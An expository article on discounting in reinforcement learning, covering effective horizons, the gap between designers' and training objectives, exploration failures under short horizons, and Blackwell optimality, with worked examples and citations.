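# Discounting, short horizons and failures of exploration in reinforcement learning

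## What the agent maximises and what its designer wants

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Most agents maximise discounted reward, which means that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. Their designers usually judge them by something else, such as the total score in a game or a machine's output over months of service. An agent that discounts heavily may reject a policy whose benefits come late. It may also explore its options too little, because the benefits of information also come late. The following pages mainly cover this effect on exploration.

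### A robot that collects cans

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook, illustrates it with a mobile robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At each time step the robot is in some state, which in this simple case is its battery charge, high or low. It picks an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) return to base and recharge. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then returns a reward and a new state. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery may run it flat, which gives a reward of −3 because somebody has to rescue the robot.

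A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, expected rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If we know the robot's battery level, its earlier history does not help predict the next state. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low".

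Some tasks are divided into episodes, which are separate attempts, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze, with a reset after each. The can robot's job is a continuing task, meaning that it has no natural end.

### Four things to maximise

Reward arrives as a sequence, so someone has to decide how to add it up. Write r₁ for the reward after the first action, r₂ for the next, and E for the expected value. Four objectives are common:

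- Total reward up to a fixed deadline: E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], with the number of steps T known in advance.
- Total reward per episode: the same sum, except that T is now the step at which the episode happens to end, which may depend on luck and on the agent's own actions.
- Discounted reward over an unlimited future: E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1.
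- Long-run average reward: the limit of E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N]/N as N grows without bound.

The choice matters even for the can robot. The textbook doesn't give specific numbers, so suppose that a search brings in 3 cans, a wait brings in 1, and a search drains the battery by one level half the time (from high to low, or from low to flat). By the average-reward standard, the robot should recharge when the battery is low, because searching when it is high and recharging when it is low yields 2 cans a step in the long run, while waiting yields 1. With a deadline, the best policy depends on the time left as well as the battery level. The robot should still recharge when the battery is low, except on the last step, when it should wait because it would have no time to use the charge.

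Under discounting, the best policy depends on γ. Starting from a low battery, waiting for ever is worth 1/(1−γ), and recharging when low and searching when high is worth 3γ/((1−γ)(1+γ/2)). Recharging is better only if γ is above 0.4. Below that, the robot maximises its own objective by searching until the battery first runs low and then waiting in the corridor for ever, which earns half the reward it could collect in the long run.

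Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) gives an example in which the best action is different under each of three objectives. The agent makes a single choice at the start. The first action leads to a reward of 2 per step after a short delay, the second to 10 per step after a longer delay, and the third to 11 per step after a delay one step longer still. Over a five-step horizon, the total rewards are 6, 0 and 0, so the first action is best. With discounting at γ = 0.9 and no deadline, the values are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. The third is best under the average-reward criterion, because a finite delay does not affect the long-run average.

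### Why discounting became standard

Discounting is very useful, though *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes it as "a kind of mathematical hack dating back to Bellman", the mathematician who founded dynamic programming.

Discounting keeps total reward finite. In a continuing task, a policy that earns 1 per step and a policy that earns 2 per step both have infinite total reward, so their totals can't be used to choose between them. With a discount factor γ below 1, the first policy's total is 1/(1−γ) and the second's is 2/(1−γ).

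Discounting also makes value updates converge. Many algorithms estimate each state's value, the reward to expect from there on, and repeatedly replace that estimate with the next reward plus γ times the estimated value of the state that follows. If two sets of estimates differ by at most d, they differ by at most γd after one round of exact updates, because the rewards are the same for both. The agent's initial error therefore shrinks by the factor γ in every round. With γ = 0.9, it is below a hundredth of its original size after 44 rounds. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. The corresponding updates for average reward lack this property, as Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*.

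Discounting also reduces noise. A sum of a thousand random rewards varies a lot from one run to the next, and discounting shrinks the contribution of the distant ones. If the rewards vary independently and equally, a discounted sum with γ = 0.99 has about a twentieth of the variance of a plain sum over 1,000 steps. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports as a general observation that neural-network agents perform more stably with γ below 1 than with γ = 1, even when the task's objective is undiscounted.

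An unlimited discounted future is also convenient because it looks the same from every time step. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, call this the main attraction of the infinite horizon, because some best policy depends only on the state and the agent need not learn a different rule for each number of steps remaining.

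None of these reasons implies that the designer cares less about later reward, but other interpretations of γ do. Kaelbling and colleagues mention an interest rate and a probability of surviving to the next step. If the can robot really had a 1% chance of being scrapped at every step, γ = 0.99 would correctly describe its prospects. Discounting can also express a wish for speed. Without it, a maze robot that earns 1 for escaping, however long it takes, has no reason to hurry. In his overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99 an exit after 15 steps is worth 0.86 and one after 17 steps 0.84. In such cases the discount factor is part of what the designer wants. But γ = 0.99 is used for many different tasks, and they are unlikely all to have a 1% hazard per step.

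### The designer's objective and the training objective

The designer's objective is the performance measure that the designer cares about, often total or average reward over a long deployment. The training objective is the quantity that the agent is trained to maximise. Van Seijen and colleagues make the same distinction between a "performance metric" and a "learning metric". The policy that is best for the training objective may score lower on the designer's objective than the policy that is best for the designer's objective, and they define the gap as this difference in scores. The gap remains even when the agent has learned its training objective perfectly, so more training does not remove it.

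This distinction is common in practice, although papers do not always state it. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) examines the Arcade Learning Environment, a long-standing benchmark of about 60 Atari games. Researchers train most agents on discounted reward but report the undiscounted score per episode. Castro accepts that this may be desirable as a kind of test, but recommends that every paper state the discount factors used in training and in evaluation, where the value for Atari would normally be 1. According to Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, researchers usually use γ = 0.99 in many simulated robotics tasks, which gives future rewards significant weight for about 100 steps, while the evaluation runs for 1,000.

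Adamczyk and colleagues call the discounted objective a "crutch" for long-run average performance. *EVAL* (2025) also treats it as a proxy, and describes γ as a setting that practitioners tune for the best results. This tuning can determine whether an algorithm succeeds. When Adamczyk and colleagues tested a standard algorithm on a simulated swimming robot, it solved the task only after they had carefully adjusted γ away from its default of 0.99. Most deep reinforcement learning methods still use one fixed discount factor, according to *AdaGamma* (2026).

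A poorly chosen discount factor can change which policy is optimal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* gives an example in which an agent starts at one end of a line of six positions and must reach the other end at the lowest total cost. The five steps towards the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each step spent at the start costs 1. Without discounting, reaching the goal costs 15 and staying at the start forever costs infinitely much. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the goal costs about 11.4 and staying forever costs 10, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal.

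But looking further ahead can make an agent do worse. Van Seijen and colleagues built a task with a 12-step deadline in which an agent with a high γ goes first for a large, distant object and runs out of time to collect a small, nearby one. An agent with a low γ takes the small one first and gets both. The high-γ agent does worse because its training objective extends past the designer's deadline. In long deployments, the objective usually has a shorter horizon than the designer's.

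In principle, a designer who wants high average reward can set γ close to 1. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) restates a result dating back to Blackwell (1962), that the discounted and average-reward objectives become equivalent in the limit as γ approaches 1. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) add in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that each environment of finite size has a critical discount factor above which the optimal policy under discounting also maximises average reward. But this critical value depends on how long actions take to have an effect, which the designer seldom knows beforehand, and most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as γ rises. Tang and colleagues report that raising γ to match the evaluation rarely works well in practice.

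### Exploration, regret and belief

The calculations so far assumed a known environment. A learning agent has to discover the probabilities and rewards as it goes, so its actions also serve to gather information. It exploits when it takes the action with the highest estimated value, and it explores when it takes another action for what it may learn from the result.

The simplest setting for this choice is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, an agent faces several machines and has a fixed number of pulls. Each machine pays 1 or 0, with its own unknown probability of paying 1. Pulls are free, but trying one machine uses up a pull that the agent could have used on a better one. The state never changes, and an action alters only what the agent knows.

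Regret is the expected difference between the total reward of an agent that acts optimally from the first step and that of an agent that has to learn. If the better of two slot machines pays 1 on 60% of pulls and the other pays 1 on 50%, each pull of the worse machine adds 0.1 to the regret. An agent that pulls the worse machine 20 times while learning, and never again, has a regret of 2 however long it plays. If it settles on the worse machine permanently, its regret grows without limit.

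Many practical algorithms follow a rule for when to explore. The most common rule, ε-greedy, takes a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. If ε is fixed, the agent explores at the same rate whatever the horizon. Much of the theory concerns Bayesian agents, which represent their uncertainty as probabilities. Such an agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible environments, and uses Bayes' rule to update it after each observation. The updated distribution is called the posterior. If the agent initially treats every payoff rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after w payoffs in n pulls it assigns a probability of (w+1)/(n+2) to a payoff on the next pull. This probability is 1/2 before any pulls and 1/3 after a single failure.

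A Bayesian agent needs no separate rule for exploring. For each action, it can add the immediate reward it expects to the reward it expects from later choices, including any improvement from what it learns, and take the action with the largest sum. Kaelbling and colleagues set out this computation for the bandit, working backwards from the final pull. The agent never explores on that pull, because it has no later choices to improve. With more pulls to come, exploring can be worth the immediate reward it gives up, provided the objective gives those later pulls enough weight.

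The training objective determines how much weight an agent gives to future rewards. A designer who plans to run an agent for a million steps would give up a few hundred of them to learn which of two policies is better, but an agent trained with γ = 0.99 gives almost no weight to rewards that come after those few hundred steps. What happens to exploration when the training objective has a much shorter horizon than the designer?

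## How far ahead a discount factor looks

An agent trained with γ = 0.99 gives some weight to every future reward, because no power of 0.99 is zero. How far ahead it looks therefore depends on how small a weight must be before we ignore it. The usual figure is 100 steps, but 69 and 459 are also used, and papers call more than one of these the "effective horizon".

### Two derivations of 1/(1−γ)

The next reward has a weight of 1, the one after it γ, then γ², and so on. If S is the sum of these weights, multiplying every weight by γ gives the same list without its first entry, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 the weights add up to 100, so an agent that earns 1 on every step has the same discounted total as if it counted the next 100 rewards in full and ignored the rest.

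The effective horizon is the number of steps that, if each had full weight, would have the same total weight as the whole discounted future. For a discount factor of 0.99, it is 100 steps. Discounting has no cutoff at that point, however. The first 100 rewards get 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of the total weight, and later rewards get the other 37%.

The same number, 1/(1−γ), is also the mean lifetime of a process that can stop after any reward. Suppose an agent does not discount, but after each reward the process stops for good with probability 1−γ. The agent collects the first reward for certain, the second with probability γ and the third with probability γ², so its expected total is E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], which is the discounted objective. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, restate this as a standard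 identity. The mean lifetime is the expected number of rewards, which is the sum of the probabilities of reaching each one, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). Some authors start counting at 0 and get one less, so in *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a mean lifetime of 19 periods rather than 20.

The process has the same chance of stopping at every step, so if it has already run for 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, it still has 100 to go on average. That chance also has to be independent of what the agent does. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a constant γ may be inaccurate when the chance of termination depends on the state or the action, as it would for a robot that can drive down the stairs.

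When a machine has a limited life, γ can be set to its probability of surviving each step. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of a process with one decision per hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, or 175,200 steps. Solving γ¹⁷⁵²⁰⁰ = 0.7 gives a γ of about 0.999998 and a mean lifetime of about 56 years. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon of the same process would be about four days.

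*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that requires a high probability of survival at one random step, rather than at every step, which would impose infinitely many constraints. The random step is step t with probability (1−γ)γᵗ. This single constraint is much easier to handle, but it puts little weight on the distant future. With γ = 0.99, a system that was certain to survive for 1,000 steps and certain to fail on the next would still have a 0.99996 probability of survival at the random step.

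### Half-lives and tails

After n rewards, the remaining weight is γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + …, which equals γⁿ/(1−γ). As a share of the original total, that is γⁿ. To find the point beyond which only a share ε of the weight remains, set γⁿ = ε and solve:

n = log ε / log γ, rounded up to a whole step.

The ε-effective horizon is the number of initial steps that hold a fraction 1−ε of the total discount weight. With ε = 1/2 it is the half-life, and with ε = 0.01 it is the number of steps that hold 99% of the weight. When γ is close to 1, the half-life is about 0.69/(1−γ) and the 99% horizon about 4.6/(1−γ), so these measures differ from each other and from 1/(1−γ) only by a constant factor. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses "effective horizon" for the half-life and calls 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon".

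| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Weight inside 1/(1−γ) | Half-life | Steps holding 99% of the weight | 1/(1−γ) at 15 decisions a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 65% | 7 | 44 | 0.7 seconds |
| 0.99 | 100 | 63% | 69 | 459 | 6.7 seconds |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 63% | 693 | 4,603 | 67 seconds |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 63% | 6,932 | 46,050 | 11 minutes |

The last column uses a typical rate for agents that play Atari games, which choose an action on every fourth frame at 60 frames a second. At that rate, γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of under 7 seconds and a 99% horizon of 31 seconds. If an engineer doubles the decision rate and leaves γ alone, the horizon in seconds halves. To keep the horizon the same, the engineer has to replace γ with its square root, which is about 0.995 for γ = 0.99.

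*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes the ε-effective horizon as the depth at which an agent can cut off its planning and still account for a fraction 1−ε of the return, provided that rewards have the same distribution at every step. If they don't, rewards beyond that depth can make up more than a fraction ε of the return, because they can be very large. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1,000,000 that arrives 1,000 steps from now is worth about 43 today. But if every reward lies between 0 and 1, ignoring rewards after 459 steps changes the discounted total by less than 1, out of a maximum of 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves the corresponding bound for any discount function whose weights have a finite sum.

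### Horizons that shrink or grow with age

Other discount functions need a definition that allows the horizon to change during the agent's life. Let wₖ be the weight on the reward at step k, counted from the start of that life, and let Wₜ = wₜ + wₜ₊₁ + … be the total weight from step t onward. Leike defines the ε-effective horizon at step t as the smallest h for which Wₜ₊ₕ/Wₜ ≤ ε. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, use nearly the same definition but specify the share of weight inside the horizon instead of the share beyond it. For geometric discounting, with weights γᵏ, the ratio is γʰ for every t.

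| Discount function | Weight at step k | ε-effective horizon at step t | Half-life at step 100 | Half-life at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.99ᵏ | log ε / log 0.99 | 69 | 69 |
| Fixed lifetime of 20,000 steps | 1 up to step 20,000, then 0 | (20,001 − t)(1 − ε) | 9,951 | 5,001 |
| Power (quadratic) | 1/(k(k+1)) | t(1/ε − 1) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln²k) | about t^(1/ε) | about 10,000 | about 100 million |

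A fixed lifetime gives an agent a long horizon when it is young and a short one near the end. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls this the correct choice when the lifetime is known, but adds that the lifetime usually isn't known, because how long people run an agent often depends on how well it performs. Geometric discounting doesn't require a lifetime, but it introduces another arbitrary time scale, 1/(1−γ). Power discounting has no fixed time scale, and its horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Hutter finds this appealing because people aged k rarely seem to plan more than about k years ahead.

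A fixed lifetime and a moving window, such as "the next 20 steps", both give equal weight to a limited number of rewards, but the lifetime ends on a set date, while the end of the window moves one step later at every step. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that an agent with a moving window may revise its plans at every step, and in some environments it postpones a reward for ever. The paper also shows that if weights depend only on the delay from the present, geometric discounting is the only kind under which plans never change merely because time has passed. Power discounting by age avoids such changes because the weight on each date stays fixed.

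Which theorems about learning agents apply also depends on whether the horizon stays bounded or grows. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results from geometric discounting to discount sequences that decay faster, for which the horizon never exceeds a fixed limit, whatever the agent's age.

### Episodes of random length

The survival argument works for any distribution of lifetimes. Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, consider tasks such as serving a website visitor who may leave at any time. The reward at step h counts only if the visit lasts at least h steps, so maximising expected total reward is the same as maximising discounted reward over an unlimited future, with step h weighted by the probability that a visit lasts that long. If half of all visits last 10 steps and half last 1,000, the weight is 1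 for the first 10 steps and 1/2 for the next 990. Using the mean length of 505 as a fixed deadline would give step 506 no weight, although half of the visits reach it.

Every policy has the same expected reward in both versions of the task, so learning in one is equivalent to learning in the other. Mandal and colleagues extend the equivalence to regret measured against the best policy that doesn't know the episode's length in advance. A policy that knew the length could do better. They use the equivalence to design a learning algorithm that plans ahead only until later rewards carry little weight. With geometric discounting, their bound on its regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes and with 1/(1−γ) to the power 1.5, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the bound by about 32. The algorithm can also estimate the distribution of episode lengths as it learns, with bounds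 of a similar kind.

Their analysis requires a finite mean length, which rules out the weights 1/(1+h). These weights are a form of hyperbolic discounting, which arises when an agent does not know the rate at which the process stops. Nafi, Ali and Hsu (2022), in *Hyperbolically Discounted Advantage Estimation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a single γ corresponds to a known, constant stopping rate λ, with γ = e^(−λ). If the agent is instead uncertain about λ and assigns it an exponential distribution with mean k, the probability that the process continues for t steps is 1/(1+kt).

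The difference is large at long delays. A process has a 0.005% chance of lasting 1,000 steps if its stopping rate is known to be 1% per step, but a 9% chance if the rate is uncertain and averages 1%, because the rate may be very low. Survival is evidence of a low rate, so the median remaining life lengthens as the process continues, from 100 steps at the start to 1,100 after it has lasted 1,000 steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the more general weights 1/(1+t/β)^α from a gamma distribution over the rate. These weights are hyperbolic when α = 1, and the mean lifetime is finite when α is above 1.

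### Search depth and episode length

A planner's search depth, the number of steps it simulates before choosing an action, can be far smaller than the horizon of its objective. Hutter notes that chess programs commonly look a limited number of moves ahead and then add a heuristic score for the position they reach. The score is used in place of simulating the rest of the game.

A reinforcement learning agent can learn such a score, namely the value V of a state, which is the expected discounted reward from there on. After a search of n steps that ends in state sₙ, the agent evaluates a plan by the expected value of

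r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ).

If the learned value V is exact for the best policy, a one-step search is enough to choose the best action, because V already includes all the later rewards. With γ = 0.99, the rewards inside a five-step search hold only 5% of the weight, and V has to supply the other 95%. V lets the planner pursue a reward 100 steps away, although the search alone would have an effective horizon of at most five steps. If V is wrong by at most e, the evaluation is wrong by at most 0.95e, so a deeper search mainly makes the agent less dependent on the accuracy of V. A deeper search does not lengthen the horizon of the objective, so an agent that searches 1,000 steps ahead with γ = 0.9 still gives only 1% of the weight to everything after step 44.

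The agent usually learns the value V from its own experience, so V may also leave out a reward that the agent has never found, an omission that matters for exploration.

Episodes can be longer than the effective horizon, as in the simulated robotics tasks mentioned earlier, but they can also be shorter. Suppose a designer resets a robot every 200 steps for convenience and trains it with γ = 0.999. The learning algorithm can include the estimated value of the last state before each reset, which extends the objective well past 200 steps even though every episode ends there. If the algorithm instead treats the reset as the end of all reward, the objective ignores anything that would have happened after it.

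### Laidlaw's effective horizon

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses "effective horizon" for a measure of how hard an environment is to solve with random exploration. The measure comes from a simple algorithm. At each step of the episode, the algorithm tries every sequence of k actions m times, each time acting randomly afterwards until the episode ends. It then keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average total reward and moves on to the next step.

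With A available actions and T steps per episode, this takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps of experience. Aᵏ × m equals Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A m. The effective horizon in this sense is the smallest H with which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time. It is a logarithm of the experience needed, and Laidlaw and colleagues compute it without discounting.

An agent can have a long discounting horizon and still face a problem with a high H. Suppose a lock has a 10-step code with four options per step, and only the full code earns a reward. An agent with γ = 0.99 gives that reward 91% of its full weight. But there are about a million possible codes, and H is close to 10, the maximum for a task of that length. Raising γ would not make the code easier to find by chance.

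The reverse also happens. Suppose an environment counts the agent's correct actions and rewards them all at the end of a 200-step episode. H is far below 200, because random play still reaches the end and a correct first action raises the average reward. But at the start of the episode, an agent with γ = 0.99 gives that reward only 14% of its full weight.

The measure predicts the performance of real algorithms fairly well. Laidlaw and colleagues computed it for 155 deterministic environments from Atari, the procedurally generated games of Procgen, and the grid worlds of MiniGrid. They compared the resulting bounds with the amount of experience needed by PPO and DQN, two widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithms that explore largely at random. Across the environments that the algorithms solved, the rank correlation was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. In the first 50 steps of the Atari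 game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. Both algorithms solved that task in under 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst-case bound for a task of its size is about 10²⁵.

In about two thirds of the environments, an agent could act optimally by working out how well each action would turn out if it acted randomly from then on, and picking the best. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments with this property and in only 15 of the other 51. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) then added randomness to the same environments by repeating the previous action 25% of the time. More than half still had the property, at least approximately. An algorithm that explored only at random and looked a few steps ahead did as well as PPO and DQN in 85% of the environments that both had solved, and never succeeded where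 both had failed.

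## Refusing a better policy and never finding it

An agent with a short horizon can fail to follow a better policy in two ways. In a planning failure, the agent knows of the better policy but rejects it because the payoff comes too late. In an exploration failure, the agent would adopt the better policy if it knew of it, but never gathers the information needed to find it. Both failures look the same from outside because the agent keeps following the worse policy.

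### The far site

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step at home. A site 100 steps away gives a reward of 10 per step forever with probability 0.2, and otherwise gives nothing. The agent can see which is true as soon as it arrives, and it walks home if the site gives nothing. It receives no reward while walking in either direction.

Staying at home for ever is worth 1/(1−γ). Let x = γ¹⁰⁰, the weight on a reward that arrives just after the walk.

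Suppose first that the agent knows the site is good. If it goes, it earns nothing for 100 steps and then 10 per step, which is worth 10x/(1−γ), where x = γ^100. Staying is worth 1/(1−γ), so going is better if x > 0.1. This requires γ > 0.9772, or an effective horizon of more than about 44 steps.

Now take an agent that doesn't know. With probability 0.2 the trip is worth 10x/(1−γ), as before. With probability 0.8 the agent is back home after 200 steps and earns 1 per step from then on, which is worth x²/(1−γ), because γ²⁰⁰ = x². The expected value of going to look is therefore

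(0.2 × 10x + 0.8 × x²)/(1−γ) = (2x + 0.8x²)/(1−γ).

Looking beats staying if 0.8x² + 2x > 1. The quadratic formula gives x > (−2 + √7.2)/1.6, or about 0.427, so γ has to exceed 0.9915. That is an effective horizon of about 118 steps.

In the table, the value of staying at home is 1.

| γ | Effective horizon | x | Value of going to a site known to be good | Value of going to look | What the agent does |
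|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 33 | 0.048 | 0.48 | 0.10 | Stays, even if it knows the site is good |
| 0.985 | 67 | 0.221 | 2.21 | 0.48 | Would go if it knew, but never looks |
| 0.995 | 200 | 0.606 | 6.06 | 1.51 | Goes to look |

The agent with γ = 0.985 maximises its training objective by staying at home. It learns nothing there, so it faces the same calculation at every step and never leaves. A designer who plans to run it for a million steps would want it to explore, because the expected total reward is 2.8 million with the trip and 1 million without. A wasted trip loses 200 in reward, while a good site yields about 9 million more than home.

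Most of the gap between 44 and 118 steps comes from the chance that the site is worthless. Even if the agent could return from a worthless site instantly, it would need a horizon of about 98 steps to go and look. The walk back adds the other 20.

An agent that refuses to go when it is sure the site is good will also refuse when it is unsure, because the chance of a worthless site only makes the trip less attractive. This has an awkward consequence for anyone who tries to repair the agent by raising γ. Going from 0.97 to 0.985 removes the planning failure, but the uninformed agent still stays at home, so the change appears to have done nothing. (Exploration bonuses can send an agent to the site at a lower γ, and purely random exploration can miss it at any γ. A later section covers both.)

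*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) reports a similar effect of γ on information-gathering in an experiment comparing a planner that only maximises reward with one that also values information for its own sake. In two tasks that require several observations before acting, the planners behaved identically at γ = 0.9, making about two observations in one task and six in the other. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking planner's success rate was 22 percentage points higher in the first task and 7 points higher in the second. In a third task, which had only one kind of observation, both planners succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ.

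### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if, for some threshold below 1, it is optimal at every discount factor γ between that threshold and 1. If the far site is known to be good, going there is Blackwell-optimal, with a threshold of about 0.9772. If the state includes what the agent knows, going to look is also Blackwell-optimal, with a threshold of about 0.9915.

Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, calls any smaller discount factor "myopic". Researchers usually reserve that word for γ = 0, but Denis argues that whether a discount factor is myopic depends on the environment. In his main example, which closely resembles the known far site, the agent can stay where it is for a small reward ε per step, or walk H steps to a place where it gets a reward of 1 per step. It stays if ε > γᴴ.

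A designer who knows this threshold can still choose a discount factor above it at which a policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal is also optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, give an example with three actions whose discounted values are 1, 6γ − 8γ², and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first action is Blackwell-optimal and is optimal at every γ from 0.5 upwards. But at γ = 0.75 the third action is also worth exactly 1, so an algorithm that solves the problem at that γ might return the third action instead. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, which is 0.75 in this example.

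In the same example, the best action changes twice as γ rises. The first action is best below 0.25, the second between 0.25 and 0.5, and the first again above 0.5. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the better of two policies can change any number of times, at any chosen discount factors. So even if an agent's behaviour stays the same as γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, γ may still be below the threshold.

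### How close to 1 the threshold can be

Every finite Markov decision process has a Blackwell discount factor below 1. This is because a policy's discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are either equal for every γ or equal at only finitely many points. Above the last of these points, the ranking of the policies does not change.

That last point can be extremely close to 1, even in a small problem. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) constructs a chain of n states in which an agent can do nothing for ever, or give up 1 unit of reward for a chance to receive 1 per step permanently. To get the permanent reward, it has to succeed at n−1 moves in a row. Each move succeeds with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. An agent that keeps trying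 will eventually succeed, so trying is best by long-run average reward. Under discounting, trying is worthwhile only if the horizon exceeds about Mⁿ⁻¹ steps. With ten states and a one-in-ten chance per move, that is a billion steps, or γ = 0.999999999.

Some formulas give a discount factor that is guaranteed to be high enough, but they are of little use for choosing γ. For a problem of this size, with ten states, probabilities in tenths and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound allows the required horizon to be as long as about 10⁵⁵³ steps. Allamigeon and colleagues reduce this to under 2 trillion. They also cite an older bound for environments without randomness. If there are n states and the rewards are whole numbers no larger than W, a horizon of 8Wn³ steps is enough to maximise average reward. For the known far site, with 101 positions and a top reward of 10, this gives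 82 million steps, although 44 are enough.

When the model is known, linear programming can still handle a γ this close to 1, because its running time depends on the number of digits in γ. But Allamigeon and colleagues note that some methods that learn without a known model need an amount of experience proportional to the cube of the horizon.

### Why the designer doesn't know the threshold

In Denis's class of problems, a small reward is near and a large one is far away. The threshold for γ depends on the sizes of the two rewards and the distance between them. Denis proves that a designer who knows all three quantities can pick a sufficient γ. If the designer knows only two, then for any γ they pick, there is an environment consistent with what they know in which the agent will settle for the small reward. For example, the designer of the far-site agent might know that the reward is 1 at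 home and 10 at the site, but not how far away the site is. Then γ = 0.999 is high enough if the walk takes 2,300 steps but too low if it takes 2,400. So to choose γ, the designer needs the kind of information that the agent was supposed to find by exploring. Denis suggests learning these quantities in a first phase and using a suitable γ in a second, but leaves this to future work.

The threshold can also jump when the environment changes very slightly. In a simplified version of an example from *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025), staying put yields 2 per step, while switching loses 3 once and then yields 2 + θ per step. If θ is 0.001, switching is worthwhile only at a horizon above about 3,000 steps, and if θ is a millionth, above about 3 million. But if θ is exactly 0, staying is optimal at every γ. A learner cannot establish from any finite amount of noisy data that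 θ is exactly 0 rather than some tiny positive number. Boone and Tuynman give an algorithm whose chance of recommending the wrong policy shrinks to zero over time, but they prove that a learner can certify its answer in finite time only when exactly one policy is "Bellman-optimal", meaning that departing from it for one step and then returning to it never increases the reward. If θ is 0, both policies meet this condition, because delaying the switch by a step gains nothing.

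*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies these ideas to language models, points out that for a fixed, finite set of training problems that all end by a deadline, one discount factor γ below 1 is high enough for every problem. This result doesn't provide the value of γ, and adding a harder problem may raise the value needed.

Choosing a γ just above the threshold doesn't help much either, because the two policies have almost the same discounted value there. Denis ran a learning algorithm that guarantees a nearly optimal result on a small problem of this kind, with γ less than 10⁻¹⁰ above the threshold. In all five runs, after an average of 26 billion steps, the algorithm settled on the small nearby reward. This satisfied its guarantee, since the loss in discounted value was within the permitted error of 0.05, but the long-run average reward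 was lower than it could have been. When γ was raised from 0.8472 to 0.85, all five runs found the better policy, although the permitted error was twice as large.

### Two tests

A designer can tell the two failures apart by showing the agent the better policy, either by starting some episodes at the far site or by adding demonstrations of the trip to the agent's training data. If the agent adopts the policy and keeps it, the problem was exploration. If it learns what the policy earns and still goes back to the old one, the problem is planning. Once the far-site agent had learned what the trip earns, it would go at γ = 0.985 but not at γ = 0.97.

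When the designer already knows a better policy, it may be enough to compute the training objective for that policy and the agent's and see which is larger. With demonstrations, an agent may also abandon a good policy because its learning is unstable, and this comparison avoids that problem.

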